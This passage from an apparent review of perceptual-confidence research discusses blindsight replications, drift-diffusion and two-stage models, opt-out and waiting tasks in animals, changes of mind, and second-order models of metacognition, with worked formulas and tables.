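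Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, replicated the difference but explained it differently. At 33 milliseconds, the shape and the mask look like a single object, and at 104 milliseconds they look like two. People can work out the shape from the blended object but may hesitate to say they saw it, so equal accuracy didn't guarantee that they were using the same experience to answer. Balsdon and Azzopardi (2015), in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, also ran a replication, and the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a forced choice that removes response bias. Defenders of the original study reply that it never aimed to remove bias. They say that people's criterion for reporting that they saw something may be what researchers need to measure if they want to study subjective experience.

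Evidence of complete blindsight in healthy people is weaker still. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* notes that early findings have been hard to replicate. Peters and Lau (2015) looked for it with a method that doesn't ask people whether they saw anything. Each trial had two intervals, one with a masked, tilted grating and one with only the mask. People guessed the tilt in both intervals, then bet on the guess they felt more confident about. Someone with blindsight should guess the tilt of the real grating better than chance but have no idea which interval to bet on.

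Peters and Lau's participants came close to this pattern, but so would an ideal observer with such weak evidence. Suppose the evidence for left or right tilt is a single number, and the observer bets on the interval in which it is further from zero. An observer who judges the tilt of 60% of the gratings correctly would then bet on the correct interval only 51% of the time, because noise in the blank interval is so often stronger than the faint signal. In Peters and Lau's survey of researchers, 94% believed that people can process stimuli they aren't aware of, but 64% said that nobody had convincingly demonstrated it.

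### Eye responses as a check on reports

The dispute over GY is hard to settle because it depends on whether to believe him when he says he saw nothing. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) tried measures that don't require a report on eight people with cerebral blindness, which is caused by damage to the brain's visual pathways. When healthy people see a target appear, their pupils widen and they blink less for a moment. The researchers looked for these responses, and for changes in tiny eye movements called microsaccades, when stimuli appeared in the patients' blind fields.

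Four patients described being aware of stimuli there on more than 10% of trials, and all four showed the eye responses. Of the four who seldom or never reported awareness, three did not show them. The eye measures agreed with what patients said in seven of eight cases. They agreed less well with the key presses that patients were supposed to make for each target. One man's key presses gave no sign of awareness, although he told the researchers he saw most of the stimuli as smudged or foggy.

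This agreement suggests that a cautious criterion doesn't usually lead patients to deny much awareness that they actually have. But Kronemer and colleagues didn't show that the four patients in the less aware group could identify stimuli in their blind fields, so these patients may not have had blindsight. One of the aware patients showed nearly the opposite of blindsight. He noticed over 90% of the targets in his blind field but judged their orientation correctly only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

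Eye responses and reports disagreed in only one case, a 72-year-old woman who showed the eye responses but reported only about a dozen stimuli, including "very slight shadows" and a red tint. She may have experienced more than she said, as Phillips would expect, or her eyes may have responded to stimuli she didn't experience. Researchers can't yet use eye responses to tell which is true, because they learned to treat these responses as signs of awareness by comparing them with people's reports.

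## What do response times and waiting times say about confidence?

For response times, unlike eye responses, researchers have a mathematical theory that predicts when a slow answer is a sign of doubt and when it isn't.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model is the simplest widely used model of evidence accumulation. Suppose a woman watches a cloud of dots, some of which move up or down together while the rest move at random, and has to say which way they are moving overall. The model treats her evidence as a running total that starts at 0. The total drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate μ, while random noise of size σ pushes it up and down. She answers when it reaches +A, the bound for the correct answer, or −A, the bound for the wrong one. Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator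 models*, give formulas that reduce to these when the total starts midway between the bounds:

share correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−2Aμ/σ²))

mean decision time = (A/μ) × tanh(Aμ/σ²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. If A and σ are both 1 and the drift is 0.5, she is right 73% of the time and takes 0.92 seconds on average. If more dots move together and the drift rises to 1.5, she is right 95% of the time and takes 0.60 seconds.

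If half her trials are hard and half are easy, her correct answers will take 0.74 seconds on average and her errors 0.88. Her speed then helps predict her accuracy, but only because the difficulty varies. With a single fixed difficulty, her correct answers and errors take equally long, because every path to the correct bound has a mirror image that leads to the wrong one, and the correct path is more probable by the same factor, exp(2Aμ/σ²), however long it takes. With a drift of 0.5, this factor is about 2.7, so she gives about 2.7 correct answers for every error among both her fastest and her slowest decisions. Response time would then have a type-2 area of 0.5, no better than chance.

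Real subjects depart from this prediction in both directions. Nguyen and Reinagel (2022), in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat*, compared humans and rats on a moving-dots task. At a fixed difficulty, humans' errors tended to be slower than their correct answers, while rats' errors tended to be faster. Simulations could produce either pattern when parts of the model varied from trial to trial. If the drift varies, some trials are harder than others even though the stimulus is equally strong, which makes errors slow. If the starting point varies, the total sometimes begins close to the wrong bound and reaches it quickly, which makes errors fast. A constant preference for one side has much the same effect, because the total then starts closer to the wrong bound on half the trials.

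Nguyen and Reinagel don't claim that these are the real causes, and note that fitting the model to data can't reliably recover its true settings. Slow errors could also occur if people require less evidence the longer they deliberate. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) tested this idea in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* by changing the cost of time. Whatever the cause, whether quick answers are more likely to be right than slow ones can depend on the task.

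### Balance of evidence

The basic model does not obviously account for degrees of confidence. The total is always at one of the bounds when the woman answers, so it is the same size whether she is sure or not. In the 1970s, the psychologist Douglas Vickers proposed that there are two totals, one for each answer, and that the first to reach its bound determines the answer. Confidence then depends on the difference between the totals at that moment, which he called the balance of evidence. Smith and Vickers (1988) worked out the mathematics in *The accumulator model of two-choice discrimination*.

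If the bound is 10 and "up" reaches it when "down" is at 2, the balance is 8 and the woman is confident. If "down" is at 9 instead, the balance is only 1 and she is not confident. Slow decisions tend to come with low confidence because weak motion gives the losing total more time to grow. On this account, decision time is related to confidence but doesn't affect it directly.

Studies disagree about how well the theory fits. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* reports that a race model of this kind reproduced its data on accuracy, response time and confidence. *Simultaneous modeling of choice, confidence, and response time in visual perception* (2022) compared several race models with other models in two experiments, and none of the race models fitted all three measures acceptably. The only model that fitted them all acceptably assumed that people also use evidence that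 arrives after the choice and a separate estimate of how easy the stimulus is to discriminate.

### Does taking longer make people less sure?

If difficulty varies, a sensible observer should take decision time into account. In the woman's mixed session, a quick decision probably came from an easy trial, so it is more likely to be right than a slow one that reached the same bound. *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* (Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen, 2014) tested whether people do this. Six people watched moving dots and gave their answer and their confidence with a single eye movement. They looked at one of two bars to answer "up" or "down", and where they looked along the bar showed how sure they were. This gave them no time to reconsider between answering and rating their confidence.

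People were less sure when they took longer to respond, even if the motion was equally strong, and when the motion was weaker, even if they took the same time. Time therefore can't be the only source of confidence, as it would be if one total always fell by exactly as much as the other rose.

Five of the six people were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger. This contradicts simple signal detection models, in which errors on easy trials should come with especially low confidence. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* attributes the result to decision time, since strong motion makes all decisions faster, including wrong ones, and people take speed as a sign that they are right.

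These are still correlations, so Kiani and colleagues also tried to lengthen decisions without making them less accurate. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they replayed the last 160 milliseconds of the display backwards, which should roughly cancel the evidence it had provided. None of the five participants reported noticing anything odd. On average, they took 223 milliseconds longer to respond on these trials. Their accuracy didn't change detectably, but their confidence fell by about as much as their slower responses would predict.

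However, a burst of opposite motion also provides evidence for the other answer, as well as causing a delay. In a race where totals can grow but not shrink, the burst would raise the losing total and lower confidence, even if time had no direct effect. But such a race would probably also produce more errors. Kiani and colleagues could have detected a drop in accuracy of about 4.5 percentage points, and they calculated that any smaller drop would not explain the loss of confidence in four of the five people. The experiment is small, but it is fairly good evidence that people use time as a cue.

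### When speed is misleading

In the drift-diffusion model, speed can also change for reasons unrelated to how easy a trial is. The table starts from the woman's hard trials and changes one setting at a time.

| Change | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None (drift 0.5, bound 1, noise variance 1) | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Easier stimulus (drift 1.5) | 95% | 0.60 s |
| Time pressure (bound 0.5) | 62% | 0.24 s |
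| More caution (bound 2) | 88% | 3.05 s |
| Noisier evidence (noise variance 2) | 62% | 0.49 s |

Three of the changes make her faster, but only one makes her more accurate. Under time pressure, she settles for less evidence, so an experimenter who took speed as a sign of confidence would think she was surest when she had most reason to doubt. Her ratings would probably fall, because in Vickers's account lowering the bound limits how large the balance of evidence can be. If she is cautious, she waits for more evidence, so she responds more slowly but her ratings would probably rise. Goldfarb and colleagues note that caution can explain why older people respond relatively slowly, so their slowness needn't mean that they feel less sure.

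Response time also includes the time needed to register the stimulus and move. If the woman's left hand is 0.2 seconds slower than her right, the answers she gives with it will look less confident. An error of 0.2 seconds is large here because the hard and easy trials in the table differ by only 0.32 seconds.

When evidence is noisier, fast responses and high confidence can both wrongly suggest that a decision is accurate. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, added noise to moving dots without favoring either direction. Their model predicted that decisions would become faster and less accurate but also more confident, because random swings bring the accumulated evidence to the threshold for a decision sooner. Humans and monkeys did become faster and more confident.

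People may also use a more general feeling of ease, which psychologists call processing fluency. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* (Questienne, van Dijck and Gevers, 2021) reviews experiments in which an arrow flashes too briefly for most people to see, just before another arrow whose direction they have to report. When the arrows pointed in opposite directions, people said the trial felt harder. After the researchers told them to rely on slow responses or a vague feeling that something was wrong, they could also say better than chance whether the arrows had agreed. The researchers asked about difficulty and agreement, not confidence, but the answers suggest that people can sense how smoothly a decision went without knowing why. Anything that makes a decision feel smoother could therefore raise confidence without improving accuracy.

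### Opting out for a smaller reward

To study confidence in animals, Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, had two monkeys judge the direction of moving dots for a drink. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had gone. Choosing it always earned a drink about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer. (Researchers now offer language models a similar choice between answering and abstaining.)

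A monkey gets the most drink on average if it opts out when its chance of being right is below about 80%. As with bets, though, its attitude to risk could shift this cutoff. The researchers also adjusted the smaller reward so that the monkeys would take it on nearly half of the trials, so we can learn little about how unsure they were from how often they opted out, and more from when they did.

The monkeys took the smaller reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on trials with equally strong motion where they hadn't had the option. This was true even when the researchers repeated exactly the same pattern of dots. A simple learned rule about the display could explain the first result but not the second, so the monkeys must have been using something that varied within themselves.

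It is less clear what opting out reflects. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* treats the higher accuracy as evidence that it reflects confidence and not lapses of attention. But a monkey that opted out whenever its attention had wandered would also be more accurate on the remaining trials. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) criticize opt-out tasks partly for this reason in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*.

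Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 neurons in the parietal cortex that fired more as evidence built up for one direction and less as it built up for the other. On trials when the monkey later opted out, their firing stayed at an intermediate level, even before the monkey knew it would have the option. Opting out was therefore related to the evidence for the decision, though poor attention could be one reason that evidence was weak.

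### Waiting for a delayed reward

An animal's willingness to wait for a reward after making a choice is a sign of its confidence in that choice, so a single trial can record both. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) trained rats to sort mixtures of two odors. After choosing, a rat could wait for its reward or leave and start another trial, so the experiment showed only whether it stayed. Lak and colleagues later measured how long rats waited.

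In this version, a rat sniffed a mixture of odors and went to the left or right port, depending on which odor was stronger. If the rat chose correctly, water usually came after 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it chose wrong, no water came, and it had to decide when to give up. The researchers also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to measure how long the rat would wait when it was right.

Each moment without water makes it more likely that the choice was wrong. The rat should leave when the rate at which it expects water falls below what it could earn by starting again. If C is its confidence, τ is the average delay and κ is the rate of reward it could earn elsewhere, the best waiting time is:

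τ × ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ)]

The researchers set τ at 1.5 seconds. If we assume κ is 0.1 rewards per second, a rat that is 60% sure should wait about 3.2 seconds, and one that is 90% sure about 5.9. Waiting time can therefore show many degrees of confidence, unlike a choice between two stakes. Waiting time also depends on when the rat expects the water and how well it judges time, and many of the rats waited longer after a correct trial.

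Across ten rats, accuracy rose from chance on trials with the shortest waits to nearly perfect on trials with the longest, but the time they spent sniffing hardly changed with how difficult the mixture was. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* also found that waiting time reflected rats' confidence much better than reaction time did.

When rats chose wrongly, they gave up waiting sooner if the mixture was easy, as signal detection theory predicts. Kiani and colleagues found a different pattern in people's errors. The timing of the measures may explain the difference. The people gave their answer and confidence together, whereas the rats could keep processing the odor after they had chosen. Kiani and colleagues expected that asking for confidence later might weaken or reverse their result.

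### Disrupting waiting but not choice

Lak and colleagues then used a drug to silence part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in predicting rewards. This didn't affect how accurately four rats chose, how long they sniffed or how long they waited on average. But their waits became a poorer guide to whether they were right, because they left earlier after correct choices and stayed longer after errors.

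The average wait did not change, so it is unlikely that the drug only made the rats impatient or unable to judge time. The effect also depended on where the drug went. In three rats that received it too far to the side, neither choices nor waits changed. In two others, it also reached a region that processes smell, and the rats chose less accurately.

This result clearly separates choosing well from waiting sensibly, but it doesn't show that the rats lost their confidence. They might have been as sure or unsure as before, but unable to use this to decide how long to wait. Lak and colleagues think the brain probably computes confidence together with the choice, in regions that handle perceptual decisions, and then passes it to the orbitofrontal cortex.

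### Could the animals simply have learned what pays?

The monkeys and rats had a lot of practice. Kiani and Shadlen collected about 150,000 trials from their two monkeys, and they accept that associative learning could explain the opt-outs. A monkey could learn that one pattern of activity in its parietal neurons usually leads to a full reward and that another doesn't, without thinking about its own decision.

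Artificial neural networks show that this is possible. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes a network trained on the same task that took the smaller reward in much the same pattern as the monkeys. However, *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* points out that the best choice in this task depends on the network's own estimate of whether it is right, as well as on the stimulus. A network or an animal can therefore do well only if it associates reward with its own internal state.

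That internal state would be a sign of confidence in the sense that it tracks whether the decision is correct, even if the animal has no concept of being right or wrong. Learning doesn't separate animals from people here either. Kiani and colleagues suggest that people also learn from experience how decision time relates to accuracy, and nobody concludes from this that their confidence ratings aren't about confidence.

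A better test of the learning explanation is whether an animal uses the same signal in different situations. Masset, Ott and colleagues argue in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* that a confidence signal should arise whatever the source of the information and guide more than one kind of behavior. They report such a signal in the orbitofrontal cortex. If an animal had learned a separate habit for each task, those habits would probably not depend on one shared signal. But an animal might still learn to use a shared signal without thinking about its own decisions.

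## Why do people lose confidence in a choice they have just made?

When someone rates their confidence a second after choosing, the rating may rest on more evidence than the choice did. Some of the extra evidence is new, because the stimulus often stays on the screen. The rest reached their eyes before they responded, but too late to affect the choice. Researchers say this evidence was "in the pipeline".

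The effect on confidence is easiest to calculate in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Log odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose a woman is judging whether dots are moving left or right, and chooses "right" when the log odds in its favor are +1.1, which makes her 75% sure. Over the next half second, she takes in evidence worth −1.5. The log odds fall to −0.4, so she is now only 40% sure that she chose correctly. If she could answer again, she would say "left" and be 60% sure.

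### The two-stage model

Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer's two-stage dynamic signal detection model (2010) adds this later evidence to the drift-diffusion model. *Post choice information integration as a causal determinant of confidence* (Moran, Teodorescu and Usher, 2015) describes the two stages. In the first, evidence accumulates to a bound and the person chooses, as in the basic model. In the second, the total keeps drifting until the person rates their confidence, and the rating depends on the total at that point.

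In the basic model, the total is the same size at every choice, so it can't distinguish right choices from wrong ones. The second stage removes this problem because the drift is always towards the correct answer. If the bound is A, the drift is μ, the noise is σ and the person gives a rating τ seconds after choosing, the average evidence for the choice is:

after a correct choice: A + μτ

after an error: A − μτ

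The standard deviation is σ√τ in both cases, so the two averages are 2μ√τ/σ standard deviations apart. The table uses the settings for hard trials from the previous section (a drift of 0.5, with A and σ both 1).

| Time from choice to rating | Average evidence, correct choice | Average evidence, error | Area under the type-2 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 s | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
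| 1 s | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 4 s | 3 | −1 | 0.92 |

The choices are 73% correct in every row, but the ratings become better at separating correct choices from errors. After one second, the evidence favors the other answer on 31% of errors and 7% of correct choices. If people could revise their answers at that point, they would change about 13% of them, raising their accuracy to 77%.

The model can also explain an odd effect of time pressure. When people have to choose quickly, they make more errors, but their confidence ratings better separate those errors from correct answers. Vickers's balance of evidence, at least in its simplest form, predicts the opposite, because the two totals can't differ much when a choice is hasty. Pleskac and Busemeyer noticed that people took longer to rate their confidence after hasty choices, which would give them more time to collect evidence. But Moran and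 colleagues found the benefit even in some people who did not take reliably longer. Their simulations suggest that the model can still produce this benefit if the drift varies from trial to trial.

Varying drift could also explain why people are less sure after slow choices. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* points out that a high drift produces a fast choice and then keeps adding evidence quickly afterwards, which raises confidence. People might therefore be surer of fast choices without using time as a cue, though they may use it too.

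The simplest version of the model predicts that people who take longer to give a rating will be more confident, but they are less confident. In one of Moran and colleagues' experiments, people took 0.62 seconds to rate correct choices and 0.83 seconds to rate errors. Moran and colleagues propose that people start by requiring enough evidence for a rating of 100%, then lower the requirement to 90%, 80% and so on as time passes. After a correct choice, the evidence usually meets the requirement early, so the rating is fast and high. After an error, the evidence tends to move away from the required level even as that level drops, so the rating is slow and low. A more complex version of Pleskac and Busemeyer's model, in which people can stop at different levels of evidence, also predicts that low ratings will be slow.

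### Changes of mind in mid-movement

In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) observed the effect of late evidence directly. Three people watched moving dots and answered by moving a handle to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved. After training, each person did 1,500 trials. Usually the hand went straight to a target, but sometimes it started towards one and swerved to the other. Most of these changes corrected an error, and they made all three people more accurate.

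The researchers estimated that the last 300 to 400 milliseconds of the display came too late to affect the first choice. To test whether people used this information afterwards, they examined random fluctuations in the motion. On trials with a change of mind, the early fluctuations weakly favored the first choice and those just before the movement favored the second. This is good evidence that people were using the late information, not just reconsidering what they had already seen or correcting a slip of the hand.

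People changed their minds less often than they would have if they had used all the evidence in the pipeline and followed whichever direction the total favored. The data fitted better if people changed course only when the evidence had gone some way past the neutral point. So the woman with log odds of −0.4 might keep moving to the right while thinking that "left" is more likely. One reason may be that changing course takes effort, and *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* (Burk, Ingram and colleagues, 2014) found that effort does affect these changes. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor sign that confidence is still above 50%.

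*A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* extended the method to confidence. Four people moved a handle to one of four targets, which stood for left or right with high or low confidence. They changed direction, confidence or both on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, depending on the person, and changed confidence more often than direction. The late motion tended to support the choice when confidence rose during the movement and to oppose it when confidence fell.

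The researchers then compared how well initial and final confidence separated correct initial choices from errors. Final confidence did better in 18 of 19 comparisons. The same accumulating evidence could explain both the initial choice and the final rating, because more of it had arrived by the time people gave the rating. Someone who had recorded only that choice and that rating might have concluded instead that people judge their decisions with a separate, better informed process.

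Later studies found similar changes of mind in other settings. In *An initial ‘snapshot’ of sensory information*, people changed their answers on 24% of trials in a brightness task. They corrected errors on 18.5% of trials and changed correct answers to wrong ones on 5.4%, which raised their accuracy from 67% to 80%. Early evidence again favored the first answer, and later evidence favored the final one. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* describes patients who changed their minds on about 10% of trials even without time pressure. A model in which evidence kept accumulating after the decision could predict when they changed their minds.

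But late evidence doesn't explain every change of mind. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) found that people also changed their minds when no further evidence was available after the first decision. Most of these changes followed slow initial responses, which suggests a different mechanism.

### Leaving the stimulus on the screen

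If, after choosing, people only process evidence they have already taken in, it shouldn't matter whether the stimulus stays visible. Moran and colleagues tested this by showing people two arrays of black and white squares and asking which had more black ones. After each choice, the arrays either stayed on the screen or vanished, at random, and people rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

Six people took part in the first experiment. Confidence separated their correct answers from their errors by an estimated 1.26 standard deviations when the arrays stayed and 0.94 when they vanished. This effect was significant for the group as a whole, but for only two of the six people individually. They also spent 0.73 seconds on their ratings when the arrays stayed, compared with 0.60 when they vanished.

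In the second experiment, six people had to wait for a beep, either 300 or 1,300 milliseconds after their choice, before rating their confidence. This time, all six showed better metacognitive sensitivity when the arrays stayed visible. The extra second of waiting also helped mainly when the arrays stayed visible, increasing the separation by about 0.30 standard deviations, compared with only 0.03 when they had vanished. Moran and colleagues suspect that the effect of waiting was modest because people often settled on a rating well before the later beep.

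The researchers chose at random whether the arrays stayed, so the experiments show that later evidence causes the improvement. But average confidence was 87% in both conditions of the first experiment and 84% in both of the second. Later evidence can raise confidence in correct answers and lower it in errors while leaving the average almost unchanged, so researchers who compare only averages may miss its effect.

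In a third experiment, Moran and colleagues covered the arrays with a mask after each choice, and nine people still had better metacognitive sensitivity when they had chosen under time pressure. They take this as a sign that some late evidence survived the mask. This result is less convincing than those of the other two experiments because their interpretation depends on assuming that theories without late evidence can't explain the effect of time pressure.

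### Confidence below 50%

The scale in these experiments started at 50%, so people had no way to report that they had probably made a mistake. Someone who was 40% sure of her answer would have had to choose 50%, the same rating she would give a pure guess. Moran and colleagues recognized this problem and analyzed only the order of the ratings, not the distances between them. But this analysis still can't separate guesses from errors that people had noticed.

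Mixing guesses with perceived mistakes can distort other measures as well. Suppose a woman gives the lowest rating to 100 answers. On 60 of them, she feels that she is guessing and gets 36 right. On the other 40, she believes she has made a mistake and gets only 8 right. Her guesses are 60% correct, which would meet the guessing criterion for unconscious knowledge. But a researcher would miss this, because her accuracy across all 100 answers is only 44%. The scale also makes her look overconfident, because it records any confidence below 50% as 50%. A scale that runs from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right" avoids both problems.

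### Discounting contrary evidence

*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* suggests that people treat evidence differently before and after a choice, contrary to what the two-stage model assumes. In three experiments with 28, 23 and 25 participants, people judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence. They then saw a second sample of dots moving in the same direction and gave a final answer. The second sample therefore always supported the correct answer, and it contradicted people only if their first answer was wrong.

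The researchers changed the first sample in a way that slightly raised average confidence without affecting accuracy. In the first experiment, people whose confidence rose more also changed their minds less often, with a correlation of −0.69, and the other two experiments showed the same relationship. Confident people might reasonably change their minds less often because they have more evidence for their first choice, but the second experiment suggested that they also accumulated new evidence faster if it agreed with that choice and more slowly if it didn't.

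The third experiment used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The researchers trained a classifier to predict people's choices from brain activity during the first sample, then applied it to activity during the second. After confident choices, the signal moved towards the correct answer if the second sample confirmed the choice, but hardly moved if that sample contradicted it.

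Inattention could explain part of this. If a person's attention sometimes wandered for a whole trial, they would make more errors on those trials and learn less from the second sample. The weaker learning would look like a refusal to accept contrary evidence, because contrary evidence followed only errors.

*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (Park, Arazi and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem by comparing evidence for and against a choice within the same sequences. Thirty people saw 12 discs in different positions and estimated the center of the distribution the positions came from. After the sixth disc, they chose whether the center was to the left or right of a line. Later discs had more influence on the final estimate if they agreed with that choice. The effect was weaker when people saw a 75% reliable cue instead of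 making a choice.

Brain recordings showed that the parietal cortex precisely registered the position of discs that contradicted people's choices, but this information contributed less to their estimates. The two studies are compatible if contrary evidence reaches the visual parts of the brain but then doesn't influence the decision. But Park and colleagues didn't ask for confidence ratings, so their study is more direct evidence for a bias after choosing than for the role of confidence.

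A bias like this would make confidence ratings too high after an error. If the woman in the first example gave the contrary evidence only half its proper weight, her log odds would fall from +1.1 to +0.35, and she would be 59% sure instead of 40%.

### Testing whether timing explains a disagreement

Without such a bias, the woman's 75% and 40% could both be accurate reports of her confidence, since she gave them at different times. The same applies if she bets when she makes her choice and rates her confidence a second later. A high bet and a low rating needn't mean that either measure is faulty, or that she has two kinds of confidence.

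Timing can even make two measures move in opposite directions. In Kiani and colleagues' experiment, people gave their choice and confidence together, and most were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger. According to *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, people who report confidence afterwards show the opposite pattern, and a single model can predict both. Errors on a strong stimulus tend to be quick, which raises confidence in them at first, but the stimulus then provides more evidence against them. The proof that a double dissociation rules out a single inner quantity doesn't apply here, because it assumes the quantity has the same value for both measures.

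Researchers can test whether timing explains a disagreement by collecting both measures at once, for example with a single movement. If later evidence is the whole cause, the disagreement should disappear. Researchers can also vary the delay before the second measure and whether the stimulus stays visible. A disagreement caused by later evidence should grow with the delay while people can still see the stimulus, and stop growing soon after it vanishes. A fixed bias, such as a dislike of losing money, should produce about the same disagreement at every delay.

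The delay is only a rough guide to how long people spend collecting evidence. *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations* notes that when people have to wait for a signal to respond, those who decide early have more time left after deciding. Their memory of the stimulus may also fade while they wait, which could make later ratings worse.

It also helps to let people revise their answer when they give the later rating. If the woman switches to "left" and is 60% sure, her choice and confidence agree again, and late evidence alone can explain why her rating of "right" fell. If she keeps "right" while rating it 40% likely, late evidence can explain the low rating but not why she didn't switch. She may be avoiding the effort of changing her answer, or her choice and rating may rest on different evidence.

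## Does confidence rest on the same evidence as the choice?

People sometimes realize they have made a mistake almost as soon as they make it. This is hard to explain if they judge an answer using only the evidence that made them choose it. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) contrasts two kinds of model. In a first-order model, confidence depends directly on the evidence behind the choice. In a second-order model, a person judges whether the choice is probably right using both the choice itself and partly separate evidence.

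### Judging a choice from the outside

Fleming and Daw propose that a person judges her own choices much as she would judge someone else's. Suppose two women watch the same dots move left or right. One says which way they are moving, and the other says how likely that answer is to be correct. The second woman can't tell how strong the first one's evidence was, but she has her own view of the dots and knows the first one's answer.

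In their model, the true direction *d* is +1 for right and −1 for left. The person has two samples of evidence, X_act for the choice and X_conf for confidence. Both are centered on *d*, with noise of size σ_act and σ_conf, and the correlation between them is ρ. She answers "right" if X_act is above 0. Her confidence is the probability that her action *a* matches the direction:

confidence = P(*a* = *d* | X_conf, *a*)

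If she answers "right", Bayes' rule makes this proportional to a product of two terms:

P(*d* = 1 | X_conf) × P("right" | X_conf, *d* = 1)

The first term is how strongly the confidence sample favors rightward motion. The second is how likely she was to answer "right" if the dots were moving right. She can't observe X_act, so she infers its likely values from X_conf and what she knows about the noise and the correlation. She then does the same for leftward motion and scales the two results to add up to 1.

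Say both noise levels are 1 and ρ is 0.6. She answers "right", but X_conf is −1. Based on that sample alone, "right" has only a 12% chance of being correct. However, when X_conf is −1, she would answer "right" 40% of the time if the dots were moving right and 11% of the time if they were moving left. Taking her answer into account raises her confidence to 34%. The table shows the same calculation for other samples.

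| X_conf, after answering "right" | Confidence from the sample alone | Confidence from the sample and the action |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 98% | 98% |
| +1 | 88% | 92% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| −1 | 12% | 34% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% |

When X_conf is 0, it favors neither direction, but she is still 69% sure because she knows that her choices are usually right.

### Noticing errors without new evidence

If ρ is 1 and the two noise levels are equal, the samples are identical and the model reduces to the first-order model. X_conf then always favors the answer she gave, so her confidence can't fall below 50%.

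Later evidence can lower her confidence below 50%, as in the two-stage model. Fleming and Daw treat this as another special case, in which X_conf contains everything in X_act plus something new, so she learns nothing from her own action. In their notation, this happens whenever ρ equals σ_conf/σ_act. For example, if σ_act is 1 and she averages the first sample with an equally noisy later one, σ_conf and ρ are both 0.71.

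In the full model, she doesn't have to wait, because X_conf can contain information that was available at the time of the choice but didn't influence it. With the table's settings, she would rate about 30% of her errors and 3% of her correct answers as more likely wrong than right.

A noisy copy of the choice evidence would not be enough for a rational observer to conclude that she was probably wrong. If she answered "right", she knows that X_act favored "right", and the noisy copy can only help her estimate by how much. An observer who ignored her own action or trusted the copy too much could still conclude that she was probably wrong.

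A higher correlation can therefore make metacognition worse, because the two samples are more likely to be wrong together. If X_conf is precise and not too strongly correlated with X_act, meta-d′ can exceed d′. Fleming and Daw say they routinely see M-ratios above 1 in real data. In their simulations, such ratios occurred alongside more detected errors. The model can also produce metacognitive bias. If a person misjudges her own noise or the correlation, she will be over- or underconfident even though her samples are unchanged.

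### Does answering change confidence?

In this model, the action is evidence about whether the answer is correct, so people should judge their answers differently before and after giving them. Fleming and Daw's simulations predict that confidence ratings given after a choice will be lower on average but better at separating correct answers from errors. Before choosing, a person can only rate the answer that X_conf favors, but afterwards she may have to rate the other answer because she chose it.

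They compare this prediction with an experiment by Marta Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. When people rated their confidence after deciding, it did track accuracy better, and it was also lower, though not significantly. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports that people had better metacognitive efficiency in two experiments when they had information about their action, and lower confidence in one of the two.

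Other results fit the model less well. Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020) found that response-related signals increase confidence but not metacognitive performance. *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* describes a study in which people became more confident when responding took more effort, with no change in accuracy. Actions evidently affect confidence, but people may not use them as rationally as the model assumes. People also usually have more processing time when they rate their confidence after a choice rather than before it, which could explain some of the improvement in metacognition.

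### Stimulating the premotor cortex

A more direct test is to interfere with the brain's preparation for an action. Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) did this in *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic pulse to disturb activity in a small part of the brain. They targeted one side of the dorsal premotor cortex, a region that helps link stimuli to actions.

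In the first experiment, 17 people saw two patches of visual noise, used their left or right hand to indicate which one contained a grating, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The pulse came either 100 milliseconds after the patches appeared or just after the response. It reached either the side of the brain that controls the hand they used or the other side. A second experiment with 18 people used a single grating in the middle of the screen, so that a shift of attention to one side could not explain the results.

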